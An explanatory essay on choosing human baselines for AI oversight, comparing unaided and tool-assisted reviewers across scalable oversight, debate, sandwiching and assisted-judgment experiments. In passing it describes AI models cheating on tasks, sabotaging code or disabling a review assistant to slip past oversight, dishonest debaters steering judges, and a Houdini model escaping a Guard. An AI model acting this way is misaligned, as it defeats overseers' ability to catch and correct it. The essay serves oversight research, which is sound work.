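# Should tool-assisted humans count as the baseline when judging AI oversight capacity?

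## What is being compared when people ask whether humans can oversee AI?

Human oversight of AI means that people judge what an AI system produces or does, and correct, retrain or stop it when they find something wrong. For example, a programmer might review AI-written code before release, or a contractor might grade a chatbot's answers to produce training data for it. The overseer is whoever does the judging, together with any tools they use, and the overseen model is the system being judged.

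It is unclear whether people can keep this up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In the leading open-source AI projects studied in the paper, the volume of code is growing while human reviewers comment less per line.

Answers to the question differ widely, partly because writers make different assumptions about what help people have. One writer pictures a reviewer reading code unaided, while another pictures the same reviewer with a search engine, a program that looks for failures and a second AI that flags suspicious lines. The claim "Humans cannot oversee this system" may be true without these tools and false with them. The unaided baseline is what people achieve at an oversight task without search, software or AI. A tool-assisted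 baseline is what they achieve at the same task with a stated set of tools, budget and time. An AI-alone baseline is what the AI tool achieves with no person involved.

### Two problems under one name

Researchers call this topic scalable oversight, a term that covers two rather different problems. The usual reference, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), describes the first. A designer knows what a good result looks like, or can find out by asking someone, but doesn't have the resources to ask often enough. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would settle doubtful cases, but the robot cannot ask every time. The designer really wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but training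 requires far more judgments than users could make this way. The designer therefore relies on signals that are easier to measure, such as visible dirt, and the robot may learn to hide the mess under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues suggested studying the problem with a learner that sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts (say, 10%), while its score depends on all of them. The human in this setting has sound judgment and lacks only the time to evaluate every attempt.

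*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses "scalable oversight" to mean supervising AI systems that "potentially outperform us" in most of the skills a task requires. In this setting, reviewers are limited more by expertise than by time, so one who doesn't know the relevant chemistry will probably miss an error even on the tenth reading.

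Later authors often conflate the two definitions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the 2016 paper with the question of supervising AI more capable than its evaluator, which is not quite what that paper was about. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, includes both the expense of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all. Bodkin and colleagues also quote both definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds expert understanding.

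The choice of baseline depends partly on whether the reviewer lacks time or competence. If a competent reviewer is short of time, a tool that reads faster is easy to justify, because the reviewer can spend an afternoon checking a sample of its work. If the reviewer lacks competence, that check is unavailable, or at least less simple. The baseline also depends on who counts as "us" in Bowman and colleagues' definition, because a model may outperform a person with a pencil and still fall short of the same person with a laptop.

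Under some definitions of "scalable oversight", it makes little sense to ask whether it works for an unaided human. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, uses the term for the hope of finding ways to "use AI to help humans" evaluate hard tasks, so the overseer has tools by definition. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones", without mentioning humans.

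### Who might be doing the overseeing

At least five kinds of overseer appear in the literature:

- A person alone. The unassisted participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had no model and no outside resources, web search included.
- A person with search and ordinary software. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, imagines people supervising an English–French translation model who are fluent in one of the languages and have only a dictionary for the other.
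- A person with a weaker AI, perhaps an older or smaller model that the overseer has better reason to trust.
- A person with help from the overseen model itself. Bowman and colleagues' assisted participants chatted with the very model whose knowledge they were trying to draw out. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite answers before a less capable judge, is a more elaborate version.
- An AI judge, with a person who looks at samples or exceptions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which turned up many cases of cheating. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.

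The kinds of help a human overseer can get are hard to separate. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) mentions Docent, a tool that helps people understand the vast logs AI agents produce and spot anomalous behaviour in them. A Docent user could be a person with software, a person with a weaker AI, or a person helped by the model being overseen, depending on which model, if any, reads the logs.

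Further down the list, the overseer can cover more material and the person does less of the judging. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. They propose audits in which the responsible staff explain their contributions, without AI help, to an independent examiner. The overseer could therefore be heavily AI-assisted in a company's daily work and unaided in its audits.

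Time can determine whether an overseer succeeds, so readers need to know the time limit as well as the tools to tell what kind of overseer a human baseline describes. For one of their two tasks, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so that they would do badly without the model. Published human baselines rarely include such details. Of the 101 reports on AI vision benchmarks audited in *HumanVQA* (2026), 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state which resources the human participants had, such as internet access, biological design tools or none.

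### Three jobs for a human baseline

The phrase "human baseline" does three jobs, and the right people and tools for one job may be wrong for another.

In an experiment, the baseline is a comparison group. To learn what an assistant contributes, researchers need similar people doing similar tasks without it. The unaided score is then the right baseline, even if nobody will work unaided in the future. Unaided groups are becoming hard to recruit. METR (2026) studied 57 open-source developers, randomly assigning each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up from AI was probably too low. The study measured productivity,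 but oversight experiments that need unaided reviewers will plausibly have the same problem.

Sandwiching is an experimental design that applies this kind of comparison to oversight. Cotra proposed taking a model that is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another, and looking for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. For example, people who cannot code might try to supervise a coding model as well as software engineers would. The help could include models that explain technical terms, or a way of splitting the problem among many workers. In Bowman and colleagues' account, the non-experts may use the untrustworthy model however they like but may take nothing from the experts, not even existing written material. The experts only mark the result at the end. The non-experts therefore have to decide for themselves when to trust an answer,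 as people would with a system that no expert could mark. Bowman and colleagues' own trial was looser. Participants could only chat with the model, answer keys replaced the experts, and each participant saw the correct answer after every question. With the model's help, participants beat both the model and unaided people. On each task, the researchers also left out one of the five participants, who had outscored the model without any help. This is reasonable because the design needs people who lack something the model has, but it also shows how much an unaided baseline depends on who signs up.

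A feasibility estimate calls for something else, namely a description of the overseer who will actually be there. If a company's reviewers will have an AI assistant, their unaided score is the wrong input, however carefully someone measured it. If the assistant might be missing or compromised on the day, the assisted score is wrong too. Engels and colleagues produced a quantitative estimate of this kind, with language models on both sides. A "Guard", typically the weaker model, tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping its oversight in a series of games, and the researchers turn the win rates into Elo ratings, the scores of playing strength best known from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the result:

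expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's rating lead, and a draw counts as half a win. An overseer who is 400 points behind has d = −400 and an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. Researchers call the overseen model's advantage over the overseer the capability gap. Under this rating system, a useful tool raises the overseer's rating and narrows the gap, so the choice of baseline changes d and therefore the estimate.

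Elo ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them. Skill at oversight also differs from general ability, so Engels and colleagues rate each model separately as Guard and as Houdini. Every Guard is an AI, so these ratings apply to human oversight only to the extent that a person with some set of tools performs like one of the Guards.

In their remaining role, humans serve as a yardstick for AI performance. Kulveit and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. The people in such a baseline do the task themselves rather than overseeing the AI, so what matters is that the comparison is fair. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend giving people the same instructions and the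 same access to external tools as the AI. They admit that this gets awkward, because crediting a model with whatever its tools can do is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and a history quiz stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet. They also want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whom a model could easily surpass while remaining far below specialists. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that claims of "human-level" AI depend on both the benchmark and the sample.

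Whether an AI outperforms humans at a task is poor evidence of whether humans can oversee it, because doing a task and checking it are different skills. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Training it didn't require people to recognise good moves, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Conversely, a model that gives worse health advice than a doctor may still know more than the person grading its answers.

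### One set of numbers, several claims

In an invented example, someone plants 100 bugs in a piece of software. A reviewer working alone finds 40 of them, and an AI assistant running by itself finds 60. When the reviewer uses the assistant, they find 65, which is 25 more than the reviewer found alone and 5 more than the assistant did.

| Figure | Claim about oversight that it supports |
|---|---|
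| 40, the person alone | What remains if the assistant is unavailable or untrustworthy |
| 60, the assistant alone | What a fully automatic check would catch |
| 65, both together | What this review process catches, with 35 bugs getting through |
| 25, gained by adding the assistant | Whether to give reviewers the assistant |
| 5, gained by adding the person | Whether the reviewer improves on the assistant |

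One could truthfully report from the same experiment either that AI assistance improves human oversight by more than 60% or that the human contributes almost nothing.

The gain of 25 makes the pair look better, but it is also easier to achieve. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that when an AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by always following its advice. This is deference, accepting the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it right. Pure deference would take the reviewer from 40 to 60, so 20 of the 25 extra bugs require no judgment. A pair shows complementarity if it passes a harder test, which is to outperform both the AI alone and the unaided person. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) use this standard in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, where they compare human–AI combinations with the better of the two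 alone.

Even the 5 needs care, because it is a net figure. Perhaps the reviewer accepted all 60 of the assistant's finds and added 5. Perhaps the reviewer added 15 and wrongly dismissed 10. The total is the same, but the second reviewer has a good eye and a bad habit, and training might help. If the person and the assistant missed bugs independently of each other and pooled everything they found, they would catch 76 on average, since each bug would escape both with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A result of 65 therefore suggests that they share blind spots, or that good finds got lost between them. (None of these totals counts false alarms, either. A program that flags every line finds all 100 bugs and is useless.)

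It also matters whether the bugs are ordinary mistakes or deliberate sabotage. If they are ordinary mistakes, 65 is a reasonable guide to how the review will perform on other ordinary mistakes. But an overseen model trying to get sabotage past the review would use the kinds of bug that the assistant misses, if it could identify them. The relevant figure would then be how many of the assistant's 40 misses the reviewer catches. If the assistant finds the same 60 bugs in both runs, that figure could be anywhere from 5 to 40, and the totals can't narrow it further.

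## What are the arguments for each baseline?

The case for the tool-assisted baseline has three premises, which different writers tend to supply separately:

1. The people who oversee advanced AI will have tools, including other AIs.
2. Developers test the overseen model with tools, so comparing it with a person who has none is lopsided.
3. Oversight methods try to build a strong judge out of weak parts, so the strength of one part tells us little about the strength of the whole.

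The conclusion is that anyone assessing whether oversight is feasible should look at people with tools. I discuss the premises separately below because some support this conclusion better than others.

### Overseers will have tools

This premise is hard to dispute. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and now chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, said that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve trying to give their models a good character, having models help supervise their own training, and watching the results closely. Nobody in such a plan reads everything unaided. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the basic reason. If you ask an AI for a long report on scientific experiments and don't understand the science, you need AI help to tell whether the report is any good.

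But if the baseline should describe the overseer who will actually be there, then for most outputs it should not describe a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence, proposes that a cheap automatic monitor look at everything and pass only suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors. A tool-assisted baseline therefore fits only the cases that reach a person, and the AI-alone baseline fits the rest.

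Having a tool also doesn't mean using it well. *ChatBench* (2025) compared AI models working alone with people using the same models on the same questions, and the conclusions varied significantly across subjects and models. So we can't infer how an assisted overseer will perform from the assistant's own test scores. With those two qualifications, the premise is a good argument about feasibility estimates, but it has no bearing on whether an experiment needs an unaided comparison group.

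### The overseen model has tools too

The second premise comes from measuring AI against humans, where Burnell and colleagues want both sides to have the same tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that testers can underestimate people just as they can underestimate models. To avoid this, testers may need to give people more time, specialist software and a financial reward for doing well.

This seems right as an argument about measurement, but oversight doesn't require the reviewer and the model to have equal resources. A reviewer may have ten times the model's resources if that helps.

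Whichever baseline one prefers, the capability gap should describe both sides as they will be in use. Suppose a model leads a person by 400 Elo points when neither has tools, and that tools would add 200 points to the model and 300 to the person. When both have tools, the lead is 300 points and the person's expected score is about 15%. Comparing the model with tools to the person without them gives a lead of 600 points and an expected score of 3%.

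### A strong judge from weak parts

The third premise concerns how oversight methods work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, developers train M to imitate Amp(M), which gives the person a better model to consult, and then repeat the process. One version also uses Amp(M) to oversee M as it changes. An unaided person is never the overseer, and M can even replace the person on an adjustable fraction of the questions.

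Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, offers a more formal version. It models the judge as someone who can take only a limited number of steps, which grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question. Such a judge may be unable to solve an enormous sudoku but can easily check a completed one. Problems whose solutions are easy to check form the class NP. If two ideally skilled debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe to be much larger. The judge can do this without searching the huge tree of possible arguments, because each debater steers the argument towards the other's mistakes, leaving only one path to follow. The DeepMind plan notes that letting debaters cross-examine each other extends the result to NEXP, which theorists believe to be larger still.

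These results are about ideal players, and a design's purpose is not evidence that it works. More importantly for the choice of baseline, an unaided person must still judge the small question at the end of the path correctly. The DeepMind plan treats people's ability to supervise these small questions as a hypothesis, and warns that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple ones. It also cites earlier work by Irving and Amanda Askell, who argued that debate helps only judges who already have some minimum ability.

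The third premise therefore requires its own unaided baseline, measured on the pieces rather than the whole task. A person's unaided ability to judge the three lines that a debater has highlighted matters much more than their ability to review a thousand pages alone.

Average accuracy on the pieces may not be enough either. A dishonest debater will try to steer the argument towards questions the judge gets wrong, so a judge who is right about 99% of randomly chosen questions could do much worse on the ones an opponent chooses.

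### Irving and Wei Dai on replacing human judgments

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, raised a related worry in the comments on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025). Irving co-wrote the post, which comes from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute. Dai feared that debate would present human judges with questions unlike any they had considered before. The judges might give confused answers, need a lot of time for philosophical reflection, or fall for an argument that works on them the way a jailbreak works on a chatbot.

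Irving broadly agreed with the concern. His team wanted to assume only that people are usually right on a natural range of questions, and to look for procedures that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from that range. He also described scalable oversight as a way of speeding up "an intractable computation built out of tractable components", and said the components can include people and conventional software.

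People who understand a domain fairly well can write a formal specification for part of it, as code or proofs, and check the specification on familiar cases. It then replaces some of the judgments they would otherwise have to make. For a program that sorts customer records, a person could confirm once that the output should contain the same records in alphabetical order. Ordinary software can then check every sorted list. The process can repeat, with people answering a smaller share of the questions at each stage.

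Irving conceded that this requires some formal understanding of the philosophical questions that people are not equipped to handle. Dai thought this made the approach basically unviable. He argued that people have no quick way to become confident that a philosophical formalisation is correct, and that several had looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. He gave decision theory and Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical account of learning from evidence, as examples, and said he knew of no real successes.

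Irving replied that both of Dai's examples had stood the test of time like Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works across a large domain. Dai objected that people can see that these philosophical theories fail on some questions but can't formally characterise where they succeed. He added that an AI that relied on Newtonian physics instead of human judgment for every physics question could be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries.

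Irving answered that an overseer can know a theory's limits without knowing its replacement. Before relativity, physicists knew the energies and lengths at which they had tested Newton's laws. Similarly, an AI could argue that a question lies outside the tested range of the overseer's theory, and the overseer could judge that argument without understanding the better theory. This approach caps capability, because the overseer can't safely use the better theory even if the AIs have it. Irving accepted that the cap would be fatal in some worlds, for instance if several AIs were competing and only the better theory gave enough of an advantage to win.

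I find Irving's case convincing for code and much less so for philosophy. In physics, we can state the limits of what has been tested in measurable quantities, such as speed and energy. Irving's evidence about the limits of decision theories is a collection of specific games in which they fail, and an overseer can't tell from known failures where the next one is. Another participant in the thread distinguished questions that take a lot of computation to answer from those, perhaps including ethics, that have no ground truth and call for moral deliberation. If that is right, nobody can score a tool-assisted overseer for accuracy on the second kind.

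The exchange suggests that feasibility estimates for assisted oversight should report both how often the overseer is right and how many questions the overseer has to decline. If a system answers 60% of questions reliably and flags the rest, its users know which answers they can rely on, which they wouldn't know if it answered everything and was right 60% of the time.

### Amplified oversight, a target that assumes help

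Google DeepMind calls this kind of work amplified oversight, and its target is more demanding than any baseline. A person should give feedback on a superhuman AI's output that is as good as they could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. No real person meets that description, even with tools, but the tools are meant to bring people closer to it.

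*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what their clients want. A second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines contain a flaw. The plan generally keeps people involved to uphold their values, but does not specify how they should be involved.

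It also acknowledges several difficulties. An AI might act on a statistical pattern, or a concept learned from experience, that has no short description in words, in which case no explanation can give the overseer the AI's reasons. Irving made a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview. Models, like people, often guess an answer by rules of thumb and write a convincing justification afterwards. People "spoon-fed" persuasive explanations might also defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having them there.

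The idea is also hard to test. Researchers imitate the capability gap by hiding information from the judge or by using a weaker AI as the judge. Hiding information only reproduces a gap in knowledge, but a superhuman AI would probably also reason and persuade better than the judge. A weak AI judge may reason so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Assisted scores from today's experiments are therefore only indirect evidence of whether overseeing superhuman AI is feasible.

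In an online discussion of amplified oversight, one reader objected that it seems to assume alignment in many places, for instance by supposing that a debater or judge wants to reach the truth. The reader also doubted that any result on current systems could show that the method would keep working. One of the researchers behind the approach replied that debaters don't need good goals, because debate is set up so that honesty wins. But the researcher cautioned that the theorems often show only that honesty is one winning move, not the only one, and that training may not find the behaviour the theory predicts.

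The reader and the researcher agreed that a human judge's motives are less in doubt than an AI's. It is reasonable to assume that a person wants the right answer, but the reader called this "a wild assumption" when the judge is another AI. One proposed solution is to use the previous, already aligned generation of AI as the judge. The reader expected each generation to be at most as well aligned as the last, while the researcher thought it could go either way, since a stronger model may be better at finding the situations in which its successor would misbehave. Neither offered evidence that would settle this. Still, their agreement about motives suggests that a person can contribute to oversight even when they add nothing to accuracy on an ordinary test.

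### The case for the unaided person

One argument for the unaided baseline is that it isolates what the person contributes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, compares assisted and unassisted participants who rated the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. The assisted participants had almost the same screen, plus a box with information from an AI fact-checker.

But a difference in accuracy between these groups measures what the *assistant* contributes. The person's contribution is the pair's lead over the AI alone, which was only 5 bugs in the earlier example of 100 bugs.

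Researchers can also withhold help with one skill while allowing it for others. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with 24 human experts on research taste, roughly the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The experts had the same AI coder and the same limits on time and computing as the AI systems, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An oversight experiment could similarly let reviewers search the web and run code but not see any AI opinion about whether the work is sound.

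People might also favour the unaided baseline as a cautious lower bound, because reviewers who can catch errors alone should be able to catch them with help. This holds only if help never makes reviewers less accurate. Suppose a reviewer judges 80% of answers correctly alone, then gets an assistant that is right 70% of the time and always sounds convincing. If the reviewer always defers to the assistant, their accuracy falls to 70%. The unaided score is therefore a lower bound only on the best accuracy the reviewer could achieve with the assistant, since they could ignore it and stay at 80%.

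The choice of participants can also make the lower bound invalid. The experts in *TasteVal* spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they began, at least two of them attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. Their results set a high standard for comparison but are a poor estimate of the minimum to expect from a tired employee. A bound measured on this year's models also doesn't carry over to next year's, whose errors may be harder to see.

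Where unaided performance does set a lower bound, people's success without help shows that oversight of that task is feasible, but their failure leaves the question open because help might have made the difference. Arguing that oversight is hopeless because unaided people do badly treats the lower bound as an upper bound.

The remaining argument is that people will have to work unaided if the tools are withdrawn or fail. This argument also concerns feasibility, and its weight depends on when the tools fail. Suppose the assistant in the bug example is unavailable for a random 10% of reviews. Average detection falls only from 65 bugs to 62.5. But if the overseen model can disable the assistant whenever it tries to hide something from the reviewer, the relevant figure is the 40 bugs that the reviewer finds alone.

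Even 40 may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer knows that the assistant has failed. An assistant that keeps running and quietly approves bad code could leave the reviewer worse off than having no assistant at all. The unaided baseline describes only failures that people notice. (Whether they can notice is a matter of when a tool deserves trust.)

The need for unaided oversight also depends on why the assistant fails. If the assistant and the overseen model are the same system, an ordinary outage stops both, so there is no new work to oversee. But if the company discovers that the system is untrustworthy, it loses the assistant and still has months of the system's work to check. I think this is the best reason to keep measuring what people can do alone. The people tested should preferably be staff who normally use the tools, since their unaided skills may have faded.

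### Yudkowsky and Irving on superhuman systems

In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs and signalling how strongly they disagreed. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected "superalignment", the alignment of superhuman AI, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled high disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

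Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, which have staff, software and money, so it doesn't address the unaided baseline. He gives reasons for pessimism in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), where he and his co-authors expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They point out that AI went from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year. If other skills follow that pattern, good tools might keep people level with AI only briefly.

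In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that one clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. This threatens the tool-assisted baseline because it implies that no helper is both strong enough and safe enough. But their argument is about inventing a solution to alignment, and pointing out a flaw in three lines of a contract may require much less ability. Several limited helpers might also be able to do it together.

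Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky about the prospects, but he is still worried. He told 80,000 Hours that none of the scalable oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale, even in a simplified mathematical model, and that AI development should already have slowed down. He expects a "phase shift" once models pass human level and people can no longer understand what they are doing. He said a perfectly aligned superintelligence could probably supervise the training of its predecessors, but developers have to use weaker models to guide stronger ones. He hopes that a model close enough to good behaviour will help to correct its successors, but says nobody knows whether it will. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, holds a similar position. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models,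 but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Irving also gave an example from Go that poses a problem for both baselines. A Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. An overseer whose approval serves as the training reward is in the same position as the fixed opponent. A reviewer might spot 65 of 100 bugs in code from a model that has never trained against that reviewer, but far fewer once the model has learned what the reviewer and their tools tend to miss.

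## Do people judge better with an AI assistant or web search than alone?

People usually judge better with an AI assistant than alone. Whether they judge better than the assistant itself is much less clear, and an encouraging early result on that question looks weaker now than it did in 2022.

### A chatbot that was often wrong

That result comes from Bowman and colleagues, who gave people two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The MMLU questions came mostly from practice papers for school, university and professional exams, so many of them required specialised knowledge. The QuALITY questions were about the long stories that participants had only five minutes to deal with. Participants answered 100 questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot, then a different 100 without it. The results cover four people per task. The researchers left out two others, who scored 84% on MMLU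 and 89% on QuALITY without help.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

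With the chatbot, the average person beat both baselines on both tasks, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. On MMLU, the chatbot added 18 points to one person's score but 12 to the score of four people voting. The average person with the chatbot beat the model by 18 points when the researchers simply asked the model each question, but by 10 points when they had it reason through the question 20 times and used the best attempt.

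Confidence rose more than accuracy when people used the chatbot on MMLU. People working alone were 54% confident on average and right 57% of the time. With the chatbot, they were 80% confident and right 75% of the time. The four-person vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions and was right on 81% of them. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and were hard for them to check.

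Seeing the correct answer after every question also gave participants an advantage that real overseers may lack. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. When people saw the correct answers as they went along, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%.

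Bowman and colleagues found little sign of learning. Accuracy with the chatbot improved by only 0.7% on average between the first 50 questions and the last 50. But people in Jones and colleagues' experiments adjusted within five conversations, and comparing the two halves of the task could easily miss an adjustment that quick.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study thought they had done well because they cross-examined the chatbot. They reset the conversation to see whether the chatbot would repeat a claim, asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and asked for background facts before asking for an answer.

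In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The gap was larger in transcripts from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model (3.6 messages against 5.8). In the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add that accuracy in the original transcripts was highest when people sent no messages. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy.

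They suggest that much of the MMLU gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy can beat both baselines without any skill at catching errors, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a person takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. They know the answers to 40 and guess the other 60, getting 15 right by luck, so they score 55. A model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't, so it scores 60. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, they score 40 + 36 = 76, which is 21 points better than the person alone and 16 better than the model alone.

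However, 24 of the 60 answers the person copied were wrong. The person avoided only the model's 16 errors on questions they could have answered without it.

Now suppose a new model correctly answers every question the person knows but is no better on the other 60 questions. It scores 76 alone, and the pair still scores 76, so the person no longer adds anything.

The strategy fits the real MMLU figures well. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the rest must know about 43 in every 100. If they answered the other 57 by copying a model that got 57.2% of them right, they would score about 75.6%, close to the actual figure of 75.4%.

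This match doesn't prove that people used the strategy. People often partly know an answer, and the model may have scored below 57% on the questions they found hard. If it did, they must have caught some of its errors. The transcripts don't resolve this either, because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations whether or not cross-examination helps.

The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, almost five points below the actual 76.8%. With so few questions and participants, the difference could be noise. But QuALITY participants, unlike MMLU participants, could ask the chatbot for a quotation and then search the story for it. Recchia and colleagues also doubt that the know-or-defer strategy was much use on QuALITY, since nobody had time to read the story. So the QuALITY result is probably the better evidence that people can check a model's work, at least when they have the source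 text.

### Questions that people can't answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment using questions few people would know anything about, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them one question from each field, with two possible answers. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

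For each question, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, chatted with the model and then estimated again. They spent about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. Their instructions included the cross-examination techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. Half the participants in the new study also saw an argument written by the model for each answer. The researchers hoped this would counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

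Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% unaided to 71% after the chat, but this was significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's direct answer every time. The group that saw the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score, and the group that didn't see them scored 69%. The arguments did not significantly change how much people improved overall. They seemed to help on questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect.

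Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong. Of these questions, they answered 72 (38%) correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants caught the error through questioning, either by drawing out contradictions or by combining several of the model's replies to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was good at deception or whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

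### Researching the model's answer online

People may have done badly because they had nothing to check the model against. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people search the web. They hired 106 UK freelancers and paid each at least $840 to work through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The fields were the same as in the first study, except that the medical questions were all about surgery.

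For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and then gave a second probability. This is a form of open consultancy, in which a model chooses a side and argues for it. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a final probability.

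Half the participants also received research guidance from GPT-4. For example, one question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed by a single word, and the guidance was to look up the exact meaning of both versions. According to GPT-4's answer, one meant "cry" and the other "scream".

The guidance didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Among the first 67 people, the group with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The researchers then changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared among the remaining 39. Subject experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so better guidance might have worked.

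The results on confidence are more worrying. After 20 minutes of online research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong and oversight was most needed. This was also true of the people who stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did give people some useful information.

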